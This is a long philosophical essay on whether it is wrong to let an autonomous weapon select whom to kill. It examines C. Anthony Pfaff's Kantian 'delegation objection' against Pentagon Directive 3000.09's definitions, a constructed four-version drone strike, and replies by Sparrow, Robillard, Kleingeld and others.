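# Is it wrong to let a mere instrument decide how persons are treated?

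## The argument and the systems it is about

In *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge in 2019, C. Anthony Pfaff wrote that if it is wrong to treat persons as mere means, then it also seems wrong to put "a mere means in a position to decide how to treat persons". Pfaff, a retired US Army colonel, was then a research professor at the US Army War College, where he worked on the ethics of the military profession. He was writing about military artificial intelligence, above all weapons that pick out and attack people without a human choosing each target, and he thought this reasoning explained a good part of the opposition to them. He does not share that opposition, and answers the objection by arguing that using a weapon that puts nobody at greater risk can be a way of acting for the sake of the people it might harm.

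The first half of Pfaff's sentence goes back to the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that one must never treat a person merely as a means. A person, in this sense, is a being that can act for reasons and to which others owe respect for its own sake. Kant forbade only one way of using people, and philosophers still argue about which. A passenger who uses a taxi driver to get home, for example, does the driver no wrong.

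The second half, here called the delegation objection, is an inference that later writers have drawn from Kant's rule. They infer that it is wrong to put a mere instrument in a position to decide how to treat persons, even if it decides correctly. A mere instrument is a thing that serves others' purposes, is not a moral agent, and has no claim to respect for its own sake. A moral agent is a being that can recognise moral reasons, act on them and answer for what it does. A hammer is a mere instrument, and so, on the usual view, is the software in a missile. Pfaff uses "mere means" first for a way of treating someone and then for a kind of object, which makes the inference seem stronger than it is.

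In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. No one may treat a person merely as a means.
2. If that is so, no one may put a mere instrument in a position to decide how to treat persons.
3. A machine is a mere instrument.
4. To deploy the machine is to put it in a position to decide how to treat persons.
5. So it is wrong to deploy the machine, even when its decision is correct.

The fifth step follows from the first four. Its clause about correct decisions needs no premise of its own, because nothing in the first four steps depends on how often the machine is right. On this argument, then, greater accuracy cannot justify using the machine. Pfaff himself writes that leaving the lives of noncombatants to such a system seems wrong even where the machine gets the answer right, and he compares it to letting a machine rule on someone's liberty in court.

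Step 2 needs the most support. Many philosophers accept some version of step 1, though they may interpret it differently. Step 3 is hard to deny of any weapon now in service, though Pfaff adds "so far at least" when he writes that only persons can show respect for other persons. Step 2 is a conditional, and the argument doesn't explain why its two halves are connected. Kant's rule concerns what someone does to a person, whereas step 2 concerns what kind of thing makes the choice. A slave-owner breaks Kant's rule without using a machine, and a machine could, at least in principle, give every person exactly the treatment he is due. Connecting the rule to step 2 therefore requires a further idea, and the usual candidates are respect, dignity and permission.

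The delegation objection would still stand if three other complaints about the same weapons were resolved, though people often run them together. First, machines make errors, and a weapon that misreads a scene may kill people whom nobody had a right to attack. Second, when that happens, there may be no one, from the programmer to the commander, whom others can fairly hold responsible, a worry called the responsibility gap. Third, a government that can fight without risking its own soldiers may find it easier to start a war. All three are serious, and any of them might justify a ban. But better sensors would weaken the first complaint, and a commander who answers for every strike might settle the second. The third is about governments and would apply to any weapon that reduced the risk to their own soldiers.

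### Which machines

Step 4 is true of only some machines, so it matters which ones the argument is about. The usual reference point is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It sets policy on who must approve which weapons and was not written as moral philosophy, but its definitions are used well beyond the Pentagon.

The department first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). That deadline fell in early September 2026, so a newer text may have replaced the 2023 definitions.

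The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". Selecting a target means identifying it for attack, individually or as part of a specific group, and engaging it means attacking it. A weapon still counts as autonomous if a human watches it work and can stop it; the directive calls this kind an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. If the reports are right, autonomous weapons already exist. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian drone in use since February 2025, as an autonomous weapon. The drone can reportedly find, choose and strike a target with its radio link jammed.

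A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a human has selected. It may search for possible targets, draw the operator's attention to them, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself to the point of impact, provided that the operator keeps control over which targets to attack. The selection can be an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class. A weapon that an operator sends out to destroy any tank of a certain model is therefore autonomous.

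Many ordinary guided missiles are semi-autonomous. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, described one to Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot believes an enemy radar is ahead and launches a missile, which flies some distance, switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. No human controls the missile after launch, and the radar might turn out to be on the roof of a school. The missile counts as semi-autonomous because the pilot had a target in mind and followed procedures that make it likely that the seeker will find only that target.

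A decision-support system is software that ranks, scores or recommends, but formally leaves the decision to a human. The directive does not define this class, and it expressly excludes systems that are not weapons. Horowitz's example is the Maven Smart System, a dashboard that combines intelligence from many sources for senior American commanders and may offer them increasingly specific recommendations. Such software is now routine. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten included tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions.

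When someone calls autonomous weapons new, people often bring up landmines and ship-defence guns. The directive does not apply to mines. A buried mine works without an operator, but it explodes under whatever presses on it, whether a soldier, a child or a cow, so it is a stretch to say that it selects anyone. Mines are awkward for the delegation objection. If a mine decides whom to kill, then the objection condemns a very old and simple weapon and has little to do with artificial intelligence. If a mine does not decide, then someone has to explain why a weapon with a camera and a classifier does, when one with a pressure plate does not.

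Ship-defence guns are a clearer case. The Phalanx is a large Gatling gun for shooting down missiles, and when too many come in at once an operator can switch on an algorithm that picks the targets and fires. That makes it an autonomous weapon by the directive's definition, and Horowitz says about 40 militaries have had weapons of this general sort since the early 1980s. The directive requires most autonomous weapons to be approved by two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before development begins, and to receive senior approval again before they enter service. It exempts supervised systems that protect a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack, so long as their targets are equipment and not people. The delegation objection is only about decisions on how to treat persons, so it does not apply to a gun that only shoots down missiles.

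The definitions do not always settle whether a weapon is semi-autonomous or autonomous. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered, and they search the area for single tanks that probably belonged to it. The 2023 text does not specify whether the commander has still selected those tanks. The same hardware can also fall into either category, depending on how it is used. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as able to fly a whole mission while an operator supervises, but in 2023 its chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each target. Used that way, the drone is semi-autonomous, even though it could serve as an autonomous weapon.

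For step 4, how a system is used matters more than how it is engineered. The objection is to putting a machine in a position to decide, and a machine that could decide but has to wait for a human's choice is not in that position, or not obviously. For the same reason, it may be a mistake to look only at the weapon, since the target may have been chosen much earlier, by the software that drew up the list. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. If that is right, a strike could involve a great deal of machine selection even though the missile only hit the target it was given.

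### One killing, four ways of deciding

A made-up strike shows what the delegation objection is about better than real strikes do, because real ones differ from one another in too many ways. A man who belongs to an enemy force is walking along a track before dawn with a mortar on his shoulder. He is a combatant, which means the other side may lawfully attack him unless he has surrendered or is disabled. He has not surrendered and is not hurt, and nobody else is near. At ten past four a missile from a drone kills him. The case has four versions, which differ in how the strike comes about.

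1. In the unaided case, an officer watching the drone's video finds the man, judges that he is a legitimate target, fires, and steers the missile onto him with a laser.
2. In the decision-support case, software sifts the video along with intercepted phone signals and names the man as a target. The officer reads the entry, decides to attack, fires, and steers the missile onto him with a laser.
3. In the semi-autonomous case, the officer finds the man and selects him on a screen. After launch the missile tracks him by itself, follows him when he leaves the path, and strikes.
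4. In the autonomous case, the officer marks out an area on a map and enters a description, men carrying mortars. The missile circles over the area, matches the man to the description, and strikes. The officer never sees him.

Directive 3000.09 covers only the last two cases. It excludes the unaided case because it leaves out munitions that an operator guides by laser, and the decision-support case because the software is not a weapon. The fourth case counts as autonomous, even though the officer chose the place and wrote the description, because "men carrying mortars" is a general class rather than a specific group.

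Everything else is the same in all four cases. The same missile kills the same man at the same minute, and he suffers equally in each. The decision is correct every time, the same officer launches the missile and answers for the death, and the war was under way long before. The three rival objections, which concern error, missing responsibility and making war easier to start, therefore give no reason to judge the cases differently. The cases are artificial, because no officer knows in advance that a weapon will choose correctly, and a real army deciding whether to buy one has to consider how often it will choose wrongly. But the delegation objection is supposed to hold even when the machine is right, so it is fair to test it on cases in which the machine is right.

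It also matters that the man is a combatant. If he were a farmer carrying a length of pipe, killing him would be a terrible mistake whether a person or a machine made it, and that wrong would overshadow any wrong in how the decision was made. Pfaff thinks the objection has less force for fighters than for civilians. An Islamic State fighter would have no idea whether a human or a machine process had sent the bomb that hit him, so Pfaff concludes that it does not seem to matter much which it was. The same is true of the man on the track, since all four deaths would look alike to him. This does not settle whether he is wronged, because people can suffer wrongs they never discover, such as a neighbour secretly reading their letters. But a defender of the objection cannot appeal to anything the man feels or notices. If the officer does wrong in the autonomous case and not in the unaided one,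 the wrong has to lie in how this man was chosen.

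## Treating a person merely as a means

If the officer wrongs the man on the track by letting a missile choose him, Kant's rule against using people merely as means might explain how. In the *Groundwork* (1785), Kant looks for the supreme principle of morality, which he calls the categorical imperative and states in several ways. One of them, the formula of humanity, requires each person to use humanity, in himself and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means" (4:429, the volume and page in the standard German edition). Humanity here is the capacity to act on rational principles and to set oneself ends, as Pauline Kleingeld explains in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’* (2020). Because that capacity is inseparable from the rest of a human being, Kant often writes simply of using a person.

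The rule against treating a person merely as a means would forbid nearly all buying and selling if it left out the word "merely". Someone who hires a plumber uses him to get a pipe mended, and the plumber uses the customer to earn money. Kant's own example was a mason who builds a house, and Kant saw nothing wrong with that arrangement. The plumber agreed to the job, knows what the customer wants from him, and can leave. But if the customer promises to pay with no intention of doing so, or locks the front door until the leak stops, he uses the plumber merely as a means.

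Kant explains this prohibition mainly through one example. A man borrows money he needs and promises to repay it, knowing he never will. The lender, Kant writes, "cannot possibly assent to my mode of acting towards him", and so cannot contain in himself the end of the action. He agreed to make a loan, but the borrower is taking money he knows he won't repay. Kant adds that the violation is more obvious in attacks on people's freedom and property. He explains little else, and much of the modern debate is about how to read these few lines.

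Kant regarded the ban on treating a person merely as a means as absolute, but he did not think that obeying it was enough. Someone who shows contempt for a person he has no use for also acts wrongly, because he fails to treat that person as an end. The Kant scholar Allen Wood concludes that readers make "far too much" of the ban, and that it adds nothing to the demand to treat people as ends. Kleingeld replies that Kant sorts the *Groundwork*'s four examples into two pairs. In one pair the agent uses a person merely as a means, and in the other he only fails to promote humanity as an end. If the ban had no content of its own, Kant would have no reason to sort them that way.

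### What "merely" rules out

Using a person merely as a means requires using him as a means. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, by Samuel Kerstein, reviews the main proposals and gives counterexamples to all of them.

Onora O'Neill proposes that an agent uses someone merely as a means if that person cannot consent to the use, and that a person cannot consent if he has no way of stopping the use by refusing. This fits the false promise, since the lender cannot refuse a trick he doesn't know about, and a mugging, since the gunman will take the wallet whatever the victim says. A jogger who collapses in a park is a counterexample. She is unconscious and cannot refuse, yet a stranger who resuscitates her does nothing wrong. The proposal could also require that the agent himself took away the other person's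 power to refuse, but then a man who assaults a woman whom somebody else has drugged would not count as using her merely as a means, which is absurd.

Christine Korsgaard argues that the nature of the action itself can make consent impossible. For example, nobody can accept a promise that he knows to be false; he can only pretend to. Kleingeld objects that this test fails to rule out a surgeon killing a healthy man for his organs to save five patients, since a radical altruist could agree to the operation. She also objects that another version of O'Neill's view, based on whether the other person could agree to the agent's maxim (the principle on which he acts), counts too many cases as using someone merely as a means. If someone lets a stranger drown because his maxim is never to help, the stranger cannot accept that maxim, but he isn't being used for anything.

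Other readers start from Kant's remark that the lender cannot contain the borrower's end. In the version Kerstein's entry develops furthest, a person cannot share an agent's end if pursuing it would defeat some end of his own that he would be unwilling to give up. In the organ case, a patient who wants to be at his daughter's wedding cannot share the surgeon's end of removing his heart and lungs, so this version correctly implies that the surgeon uses him merely as a means. But it gives the wrong result for competition. Two players who each want to finish the year ranked first cannot share each other's end, so it implies that each uses the other merely as a means, even if both keep to every rule of the game.

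Kleingeld thinks that Kant meant actual consent. On her account, an agent uses someone merely as a means if he uses her without making that use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on her genuine consent. Kleingeld includes the clause about moral principle because of cases like this one. A genocidal dictator subjects people from the group she is exterminating to dangerous medical experiments. One of them, an extreme utilitarian, consents because he believes the results will be worth his agony. The dictator laughs when she hears of it. If the victim's consent were all that mattered, she would be using everyone except him merely as a means, although she treats him exactly as she treats the rest. On Kleingeld's account she uses him merely as a means too, because his consent had no bearing on what she was prepared to do.

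The agent's reasoning can also clear him of using someone merely as a means. In *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, a reply to critics, Kleingeld (2024) describes a careful researcher who believes that all her test subjects have consented, when in fact one subject's identical twin consented instead. The researcher has not used that subject merely as a means, though she would have if the mistake had been her own fault. A different kind of case is awkward for the view that actual consent is required. A doctor enrolls an unconscious emergency patient in a study of an experimental treatment, the only one that could save him. In a more trivial case, a woman moves so that a stranger's body keeps the sun out of her eyes. Neither the patient nor the stranger has consented, but it is hard to believe that either has a complaint.

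Derek Parfit took "merely" literally. On his rough definition, an agent uses someone merely as a means if he uses her, regards her as a mere tool, ignoring her well-being and moral claims, and would treat her in whatever way best served his aims. A kidnapper who would do anything to her hostage for the ransom fits the definition. So does a gangster who sees the barista as a device for producing coffee, but he doesn't seem to do anything wrong when he buys his coffee and leaves. The definition also leaves out some of the people Kant had in mind. A swindler who would call off his false promise if it were going to bankrupt the lender gives some weight to the lender's well-being, so he doesn't fit the definition even though he swindles the lender.

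Parfit also proposed, roughly, that an agent does not use people merely as a means if he takes care to use them only in ways to which they would have sufficient reason to consent. In the standard counterexample, a pedestrian is standing on a trapdoor above a railway line. A bystander can open it, and the pedestrian's body will stop a train that is about to kill five people. Saving five lives might give the pedestrian sufficient reason to consent, even if he also has sufficient reason to refuse. If so, the bystander who drops him onto the line does not use him merely as a means, which many philosophers find very hard to accept.

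These disputes affect how strong step 1 of the argument is. Suppose the only way to save a million people from a nuclear explosion is to use one person without giving him a chance to refuse. Some philosophers think using him would be permissible. They conclude that there is always a strong reason against using a person merely as a means, but other reasons can outweigh it. If they are right, the delegation objection cannot rely on Kant's rule as an absolute prohibition. An army could then argue that a sufficiently accurate machine saves enough lives to justify whatever wrong there is in using it.

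### Using people and removing them

The only thing the officer wants from the man is that he stop being on the track with a mortar. If the man had gone home for good at four o'clock, the officer would have had what he wanted without firing. The customer with the leaking pipe, by contrast, needs the plumber to stay, because the pipe will keep leaking if the plumber goes home.

Whether the officer uses the man depends on what counts as using someone. On a simple definition, an agent uses another person if he intentionally does something to her in order to achieve one of his ends. By that definition the officer uses the man, just as someone who punches a mugger to get free uses the mugger. But the definition seems too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of an usher at a concert who pushes a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall from a balcony. The usher hasn't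 used the spectator, who was just in the way. Kerstein and others therefore add that the agent must intend the other's presence or participation to contribute to the end. The man's presence contributes nothing to the officer's aim, just as the spectator's contributed nothing to saving the child. Kerstein also holds that an agent uses a person by using her capacities, an idea that a review of his book *How to Treat Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls fruitful. The officer doesn't use any of the man's capacities.

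Warren Quinn based a moral distinction on a similar thought. The doctrine of double effect holds that a harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong as a means to the same good. Quinn's version, in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), counts against any choice that involves directly intending to affect someone in a way that will harm him. Quinn argued that such choices are harder to justify because the agent presumes that the victim is available for his purposes. He called the agency opportunistic when the agent benefits from the victim's presence, and eliminative when the agent removes an obstacle or danger that the victim presents. A bomber who kills civilians to frighten their government into surrender acts opportunistically. The officer acts eliminatively, and the charge of presumption fits him badly because he would have preferred that the man had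 never come. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, criticises Quinn's reformulation, but one can accept the contrast between using and eliminating without accepting the doctrine.

An attacker can fall on either side of this line. When two muggers attack a woman, she eliminates a threat if she punches one to get free, but she uses him if she shoves him into the other so that both fall over. The officer might also have used the man on the track, by killing him to scare the people of the next village or to find out how well a new seeker follows a moving target. An officer could have such ugly reasons as easily in the unaided case as in the autonomous one.

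As the story stands, nobody uses the man, so nobody uses him merely as a means, whichever account of "merely" is correct. Even if a defender of the delegation objection insists on the simple definition, by which the officer does use him, the accounts of "merely" give her little help in distinguishing the autonomous case from the others.

A test of actual consent would rule out too much. The man has not agreed to die in any of the four cases, and the officer never makes the strike conditional on his agreement, but the same is true of practically every killing in war. A test of shared ends gives a similar result. The man wants to stay alive and fire his mortar, so he cannot share the officer's aim of stopping him, whether the officer or a missile selects him. Whether he would have sufficient reason to consent depends on the justice of the war and on how many people his mortar would have killed,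 and those facts are the same in all four cases.

The case is more complicated on O'Neill's account. The man does not know that a missile is coming, so he cannot stop it by refusing, but he might throw down the mortar and put up his hands at the last moment. An officer steering the missile with a laser could then swing it away, while a missile built only to detect mortars might carry on. This difference could save a life, but it depends on whether someone or something can still turn the weapon aside. An artillery crew cannot call back a shell after a human has chosen the target, and an engineer might one day build a missile that recognises surrender.

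Parfit's definition depends on the officer's attitude, and in any of the cases he could care about the man or not. In the unaided case he may watch the man for an hour and feel the seriousness of killing him, or he may see only a grey shape and want to finish his shift early. In the autonomous case he never sees the man, but he may have spent the whole evening narrowing the description so that no farmer with a length of pipe would match it. An army might find that officers who never see their targets become more callous over time. That would be a good reason to worry about such weapons, but it is a prediction about how officers will change, and the delegation objection is supposed to hold even for a conscientious officer.

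### Treating a person as a thing

The man may still have a complaint. A nephew who poisons a rival heir to remove an obstacle doesn't use him, but still murders him. Kleingeld discusses a case in which chemicals from a mine poison a neighbour's well. If the mine's owner deliberately used the neighbour's land as a dump without asking her, he used her merely as a means. If he just didn't care where the chemicals went, he didn't use her, but he still broke the formula of humanity because he failed to treat her as an end. Any wrong to the man on the track is more likely to be of this second kind.

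Scholars disagree about whether the formula applies to people whom nobody is using. *The Use of the Formula of Humanity* argues that if the ban covers only the people we use, then the demand to use them as ends also covers only those people, and the formula would give us no positive duties to anyone else. The article proposes limiting only the ban to people we use. Kleingeld allows something similar, since she thinks "treating" or "regarding" may be the right word for our attitude to people as ends. But she objects to the English translations that put "treat" in the ban itself, where Kant wrote "use". Pfaff's sentence follows those translations in speaking of treating persons as mere means, which makes the ban sound as if it covered everything that anyone might do to a person, including killing him as a threat.

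Suppose the formula does protect the man, and that what it forbids is treating him as a mere thing. A thing has no claims. An engineer who blows up an abandoned truck may have to think about who is standing nearby, but he doesn't have to ask whether the truck has done anything to lose its protection. The man with the mortar does have claims, since even a combatant may not be attacked once he has surrendered. To treat him as a mere thing would be to kill him as the engineer blows up the truck, without regard to whether he had any such claim. Treating someone as an obstacle is not as bad as this, since the usher who treated the spectator as an obstacle still would not have thrown her off the balcony.

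People can sincerely profess Kant's rule and still treat others as things, by not counting them as persons. Kant did this himself. Kleingeld points out that Kant defended race-based slavery around the time he wrote the *Groundwork*, and that he probably gave up his racial hierarchy only in the mid-1790s.

By this standard, the officer would treat the man as a thing in the unaided case if he fired without caring whether the man had surrendered, and he could avoid doing so in the autonomous case. He may have chosen the description because men carrying mortars in that place are open to attack, and he may have held the missile back until he was confident that it would spare anyone with raised hands. The missile does not consider the man's claims, but a bullet doesn't either. Someone who thinks the man is still treated as a thing in the autonomous case must therefore say that the officer's concern,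 though genuine, was too general, and that somebody has to consider this particular man before killing him. Thomas Nagel's idea that one can fight an enemy and still respect him might support that view, and so might an appeal to human dignity, but Kant's ban on using people merely as means does not.

### The gap in the argument

Pfaff repeated his inference a year after first publishing it, in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (2020). There he puts quotation marks around "mere means" when the phrase refers to the machine, perhaps because he noticed the shift in its meaning. He also claims only that it "seems wrong" to put such a thing in a position to decide. The caution is sensible, because the inference is not valid as it stands.

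The rule that we should not treat persons as F does not imply that we should not let an F decide about them. A host should not treat his guests as servants, but a servant may decide where the guests sit. It is wrong to treat innocent people as convicts, but that alone is no reason to keep a man with an old conviction off a jury. The same holds for instruments. Suppose a medic has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it equally, so she tosses a coin. The coin is a mere instrument, and it settles who lives. But she has not treated either patient as a thing. She tossed the coin because both had an equal claim to the drug.

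One could reply that a coin doesn't really decide anything, but that again raises the difficulty about mines and the question of why a missile should be any different.

The inference fails because Kant's rule is addressed to agents. On Kleingeld's reading, it constrains the maxims on which people act, and a missile has no maxims. Ulgen (2017), in *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, stresses Kant's related point that only rational beings with wills of their own can make moral rules and be subject to them. It follows that the missile can neither keep Kant's rule nor break it, but not that a thing outside the moral law should never determine what happens to people who are subject to that law. The officer can keep the rule or break it, depending on how he treats the man.

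The objection therefore needs another premise. A defender could assert that whoever lets a mere instrument decide about a person thereby treats that person as a mere thing. That would make the argument valid, but it would also imply that the medic acts wrongly. A useful premise would have to imply that the autonomous case is wrong even when the missile chooses correctly, without implying the same about lotteries, mines and fixed rules. Otherwise, the defender would need a good reason for condemning those too.

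Lotteries remain counterexamples even if the premise is restricted to matters of life and death. The medic's coin toss is one such case, and armies have drafted conscripts by lot, knowing that some would die because of the draw. A defender might reply that a lottery is acceptable when there is no reason to prefer one person to another, whereas there are always reasons for and against killing a particular man, and someone ought to weigh them. That may well be right, but the wrong would then be the failure to weigh those reasons, and a careless human can also fail to weigh them.

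Mines look like an easier case because many people already condemn them, usually for killing farmers and children long after a war has ended. That objection doesn't apply to a mine that switches itself off after a day, on a path that only soldiers use. Anyone who objects to the autonomous missile but not to this mine has to find something that only the missile does to its victim, and it can't be poorer discrimination, because the missile is more discriminating than the mine.

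The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy combatants in the way that accepted weapons do. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, argues that this distinction is illusory and so cannot support a moral difference between the two kinds of weapon.

Fixed rules are the hardest of the three to set aside. Suppose the officer gives his description, men carrying mortars, to a sniper instead of a missile, and orders him to shoot anyone who fits it without further thought. The sniper obeys, and the man on the track gets no more consideration than if the officer had used the missile. If the premise requires someone to weigh each case individually, then the sniper also acts wrongly, as do many soldiers who follow orders in ordinary wars. The sniper meets the requirement if it is only that a human pull the trigger, but then it is hard to see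 what the man gains from it. The defender's best reply is probably that the sniper could have refused and the missile could not. She would still have to explain why a power the sniper never used makes any difference to the man he shot.

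## Whether an instrument can decide

The sniper who receives the officer's order is a person, so he can decide whether to obey it. The delegation objection works only if the missile decides something too (step 4) and is also a mere instrument (step 3), and it is hard to see how both can be true.

If the missile is a mere instrument, the officer decides that any man carrying a mortar in that area is to die, and he kills with the missile as he might with a rifle. Nobody thinks a rifle decides anything. So the officer hasn't put the missile in a position to decide, and step 4 is false. If the missile really does decide, it presumably takes some facts as reasons to kill a man and others as reasons to spare him. Anything that can do that seems to be more than an instrument, so step 3 is in doubt.

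The dilemma isn't exhaustive, because a thing can select a victim without being able to weigh moral reasons. Suppose a farmer lets his guard dog loose on two burglars and it bites the taller one. The dog, not the farmer, picked him, yet no one would call the dog a moral agent. But a dog isn't a mere instrument either, because people owe it some consideration for its own sake. The objection still requires an example of something that selects people but to which nobody owes anything.

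MacIntosh (2017) sees little difference between deploying a robot and deploying a soldier, a police officer or a lawyer, since in each case someone deputises an agent he does not then directly control. This is a fair answer to anyone who objects to the loss of control as such. Under the delegation objection, however, people may still delegate to other people, so the comparison answers that objection only if a robot, unlike a rifle, is the sort of thing one can deputise.

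### "Killer robots" or "robots for killing"

Sparrow's 2016 article on autonomous weapons has the same title as the reply to it, *Robots and Respect*. He addresses the dilemma there in a section on whether such weapons are "killer robots" or "robots for killing". He defines an autonomous weapon roughly as the Pentagon does, but adds that it must be so complex that "even when it is functioning perfectly, there remains some uncertainty" about whom or what it will attack, and why.

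Sparrow added the uncertainty clause to leave out weapons like the Phalanx gun, which he considers merely automatic. He wanted to pick out machines whose behaviour people struggle to explain without supposing that the machine has reasons. A chess player supposes this when she says her computer moved its queen because it wanted her rook. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of explanation the intentional stance. Sparrow's clearest example is a weapon whose behaviour comes largely from machine learning.

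Uncertainty doesn't make something a decider, though. A working roulette wheel is completely unpredictable, and a soldier who lays a mine has no idea whom it will kill. The words "and why" in Sparrow's definition are more useful because they rule out the mine, since everyone knows why a mine goes off. But if engineers can't explain why a machine did something, that isn't evidence that it had a reason. The chess player may find it useful to talk about what her computer wants, even if it doesn't want anything.

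Sparrow's strongest argument, that a robot cannot respect the people it kills, treats the robot as the killer. He admits that this seems problematic unless the robot is a moral agent. One could equally think of the robot as a tool that one person uses to kill another, even though nobody knows in advance who the victim will be. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know who is there either, and when a soldier lays a mine, it isn't yet settled who it will kill. People still say that the officer and the soldier killed someone.

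But Sparrow doesn't give up the other picture altogether. He writes that the more the advocates of these weapons praise their capacity to make complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that the weapons only transmit the intentions of whoever launched them. He is tempted by the idea of an "artificial agent" that falls short of being a moral agent but still comes between the officer and the person who dies. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, doubt that anything less than a full moral agent could do this, and a full moral agent would be able to show the respect that Sparrow finds missing. Sparrow suspects that his idea depends on a more demanding notion of autonomy than the one he started with. He also concedes that at least some of the weapons that laboratories are designing seem to have no agency.

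In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), the philosopher Michael Robillard argues that critics of autonomous weapons imagine a machine that makes genuine decisions without being morally responsible for them, and that this idea is incoherent. He thinks the weapon is either a genuine agent, which bears responsibility and may have rights or interests of its own, or what he calls a socially constructed institution in physical form. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), a blog post drawn from the paper, he explains the comparison with institutions by saying that a set of decision procedures can exist as software or as an office building full of workers. He thinks the choice between them makes no moral difference.

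On this view, the missile in the autonomous case carries out a conditional order: if a man carrying a mortar appears in this area, attack him. People gave the order earlier, and the condition was met at ten past four. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) similarly describes these weapons as executing targeting decisions that their human programmers made. In the same way, when a woman tells her bank to sell her shares if the price drops below forty dollars, she makes the decision, not the bank's computer, even if the sale happens while she is asleep.

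Robillard's choice between agent and institution leaves out some cases. By an agent he means something that can guide itself by moral and other reasons, can bear responsibility, and can have rights or interests, but a thing can have some of these capacities without the others. The farmer's dog has interests but can't bear responsibility, so the farmer has to answer for the bite, as Robillard would expect. But the dog still chose which burglar to bite. So even if only people are responsible for a killing, something else may have selected the victim.

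A more common reply to Robillard is that a machine that has learned its behaviour may not be following anyone's order. Sparrow (2007) had already raised the worry about a responsibility gap in *Killer Robots*. In the summary Madock (2024) gives in *Robot warfare*, Sparrow argues that even limited autonomy implies that the programmer is not the author of what the machine does, because otherwise the weapon would not be autonomous in the relevant sense. That makes the point true by definition and leaves open whether any particular weapon is autonomous in that sense.

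Robillard allows that he could be wrong about learning algorithms, and that one might some day make a machine's decisions truly its own. But he insists that the machine would then be a genuine agent, not "some weird moral chimera". He also grants that the weapon may do something nobody intended, but replies that the same happens wherever many people act together. For example, an insurance office can reject a claim that every clerk there would have paid. This is a good answer to the worry that no single person planned the result, but it doesn't show that people had already made every decision.

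### Settling an outcome without deciding it

An instrument may be able to do something between deciding and obeying, which is to settle an outcome. A process settles an outcome if the outcome depends on how the process turns out and nobody fixed the outcome beforehand. Deciding, in the full sense, means choosing for a reason. On this view, the missile might settle who dies without deciding anything. How plausible that is depends on what people have left for the process to settle, so it helps to start with simpler devices.

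When the medic with one dose tosses her coin, she has already decided that her two patients have an equal claim to it, that the toss will determine who gets it, and that heads stands for the woman on the left. If the woman on the left gets the drug, the only explanation is that the coin landed heads, since nobody decided that she should get it instead of the other patient. The medic does also decide to follow the result, because she could still ignore it after the toss.

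A soldier who buries a landmine decides, perhaps weeks before anyone dies, to attack whoever steps on that spot. Sparrow puts mines at the bottom of his scale of autonomy, and puts "decide" in quotation marks when he applies the word to them. The Forge, an Australian defence website, describes a similar scale on which a mine has very little "autonomy power", because detonating is the only thing it can do without a human. The soldier knows exactly what will set the mine off, but he doesn't know who will be there, because that depends on who chooses to walk down the path. So the mine does very little to determine who is attacked, which is probably why it seemed a stretch to say that it selects anyone.

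A fixed triage rule involves more reasoning, but all of it happens before the rule is applied. Suppose a hospital committee decides in January that when ventilators run short, the patient with the best chance of survival, as measured by five blood tests, will get one. In March two patients need the last ventilator. A nurse enters their results and gives the ventilator to the woman with the higher score. The committee had never heard of her, but it had decided what to do about anyone in her position. If the other patient's son asks why she got the ventilator, the hospital can give him the committee's reasons.

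Those would still be the committee's reasons if a spreadsheet added up the scores, so Robillard's comparison between software and an office works well here. Unlike the spreadsheet, the nurse could notice that a result is absurd for the patient in front of her, realise that somebody has mixed up the samples, and stop. But stopping wouldn't overrule the committee, because the committee never meant to give people ventilators based on someone else's blood.

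Many more people contribute to a learned classifier, which is software that sorts things into categories after training on examples. Months before the strike, annotators mark which of thousands of images show a man carrying a mortar. Engineers choose the images, train the software on them, and set how confident it must be before the missile attacks. Testers decide that it makes few enough mistakes. On the night, the officer picks an area and launches. But the classifier, rather than any of these people, settles at ten past four that a particular grey shape is a man with a mortar. It uses a test that training produced and that possibly nobody can state.

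The reply to Robillard is therefore right that whoever lays a mine knows the condition that will set it off, while nobody wrote down the condition that sets off the missile. But this difference matters less than it seems to when the strike is correct. The officer ordered an attack on men carrying mortars, and the man on the track was carrying one, so he falls under the order as the officer meant it, however the missile recognised him. People can't always explain how they recognise things either. A man may know his sister by her walk from across a field and be unable to describe it. If the classifier had picked out the man because of the hour or a smudge on the lens, it would have been right by luck. An officer shouldn't trust a weapon like that, but only because it is unreliable, not because nobody wrote down the condition that sets it off.

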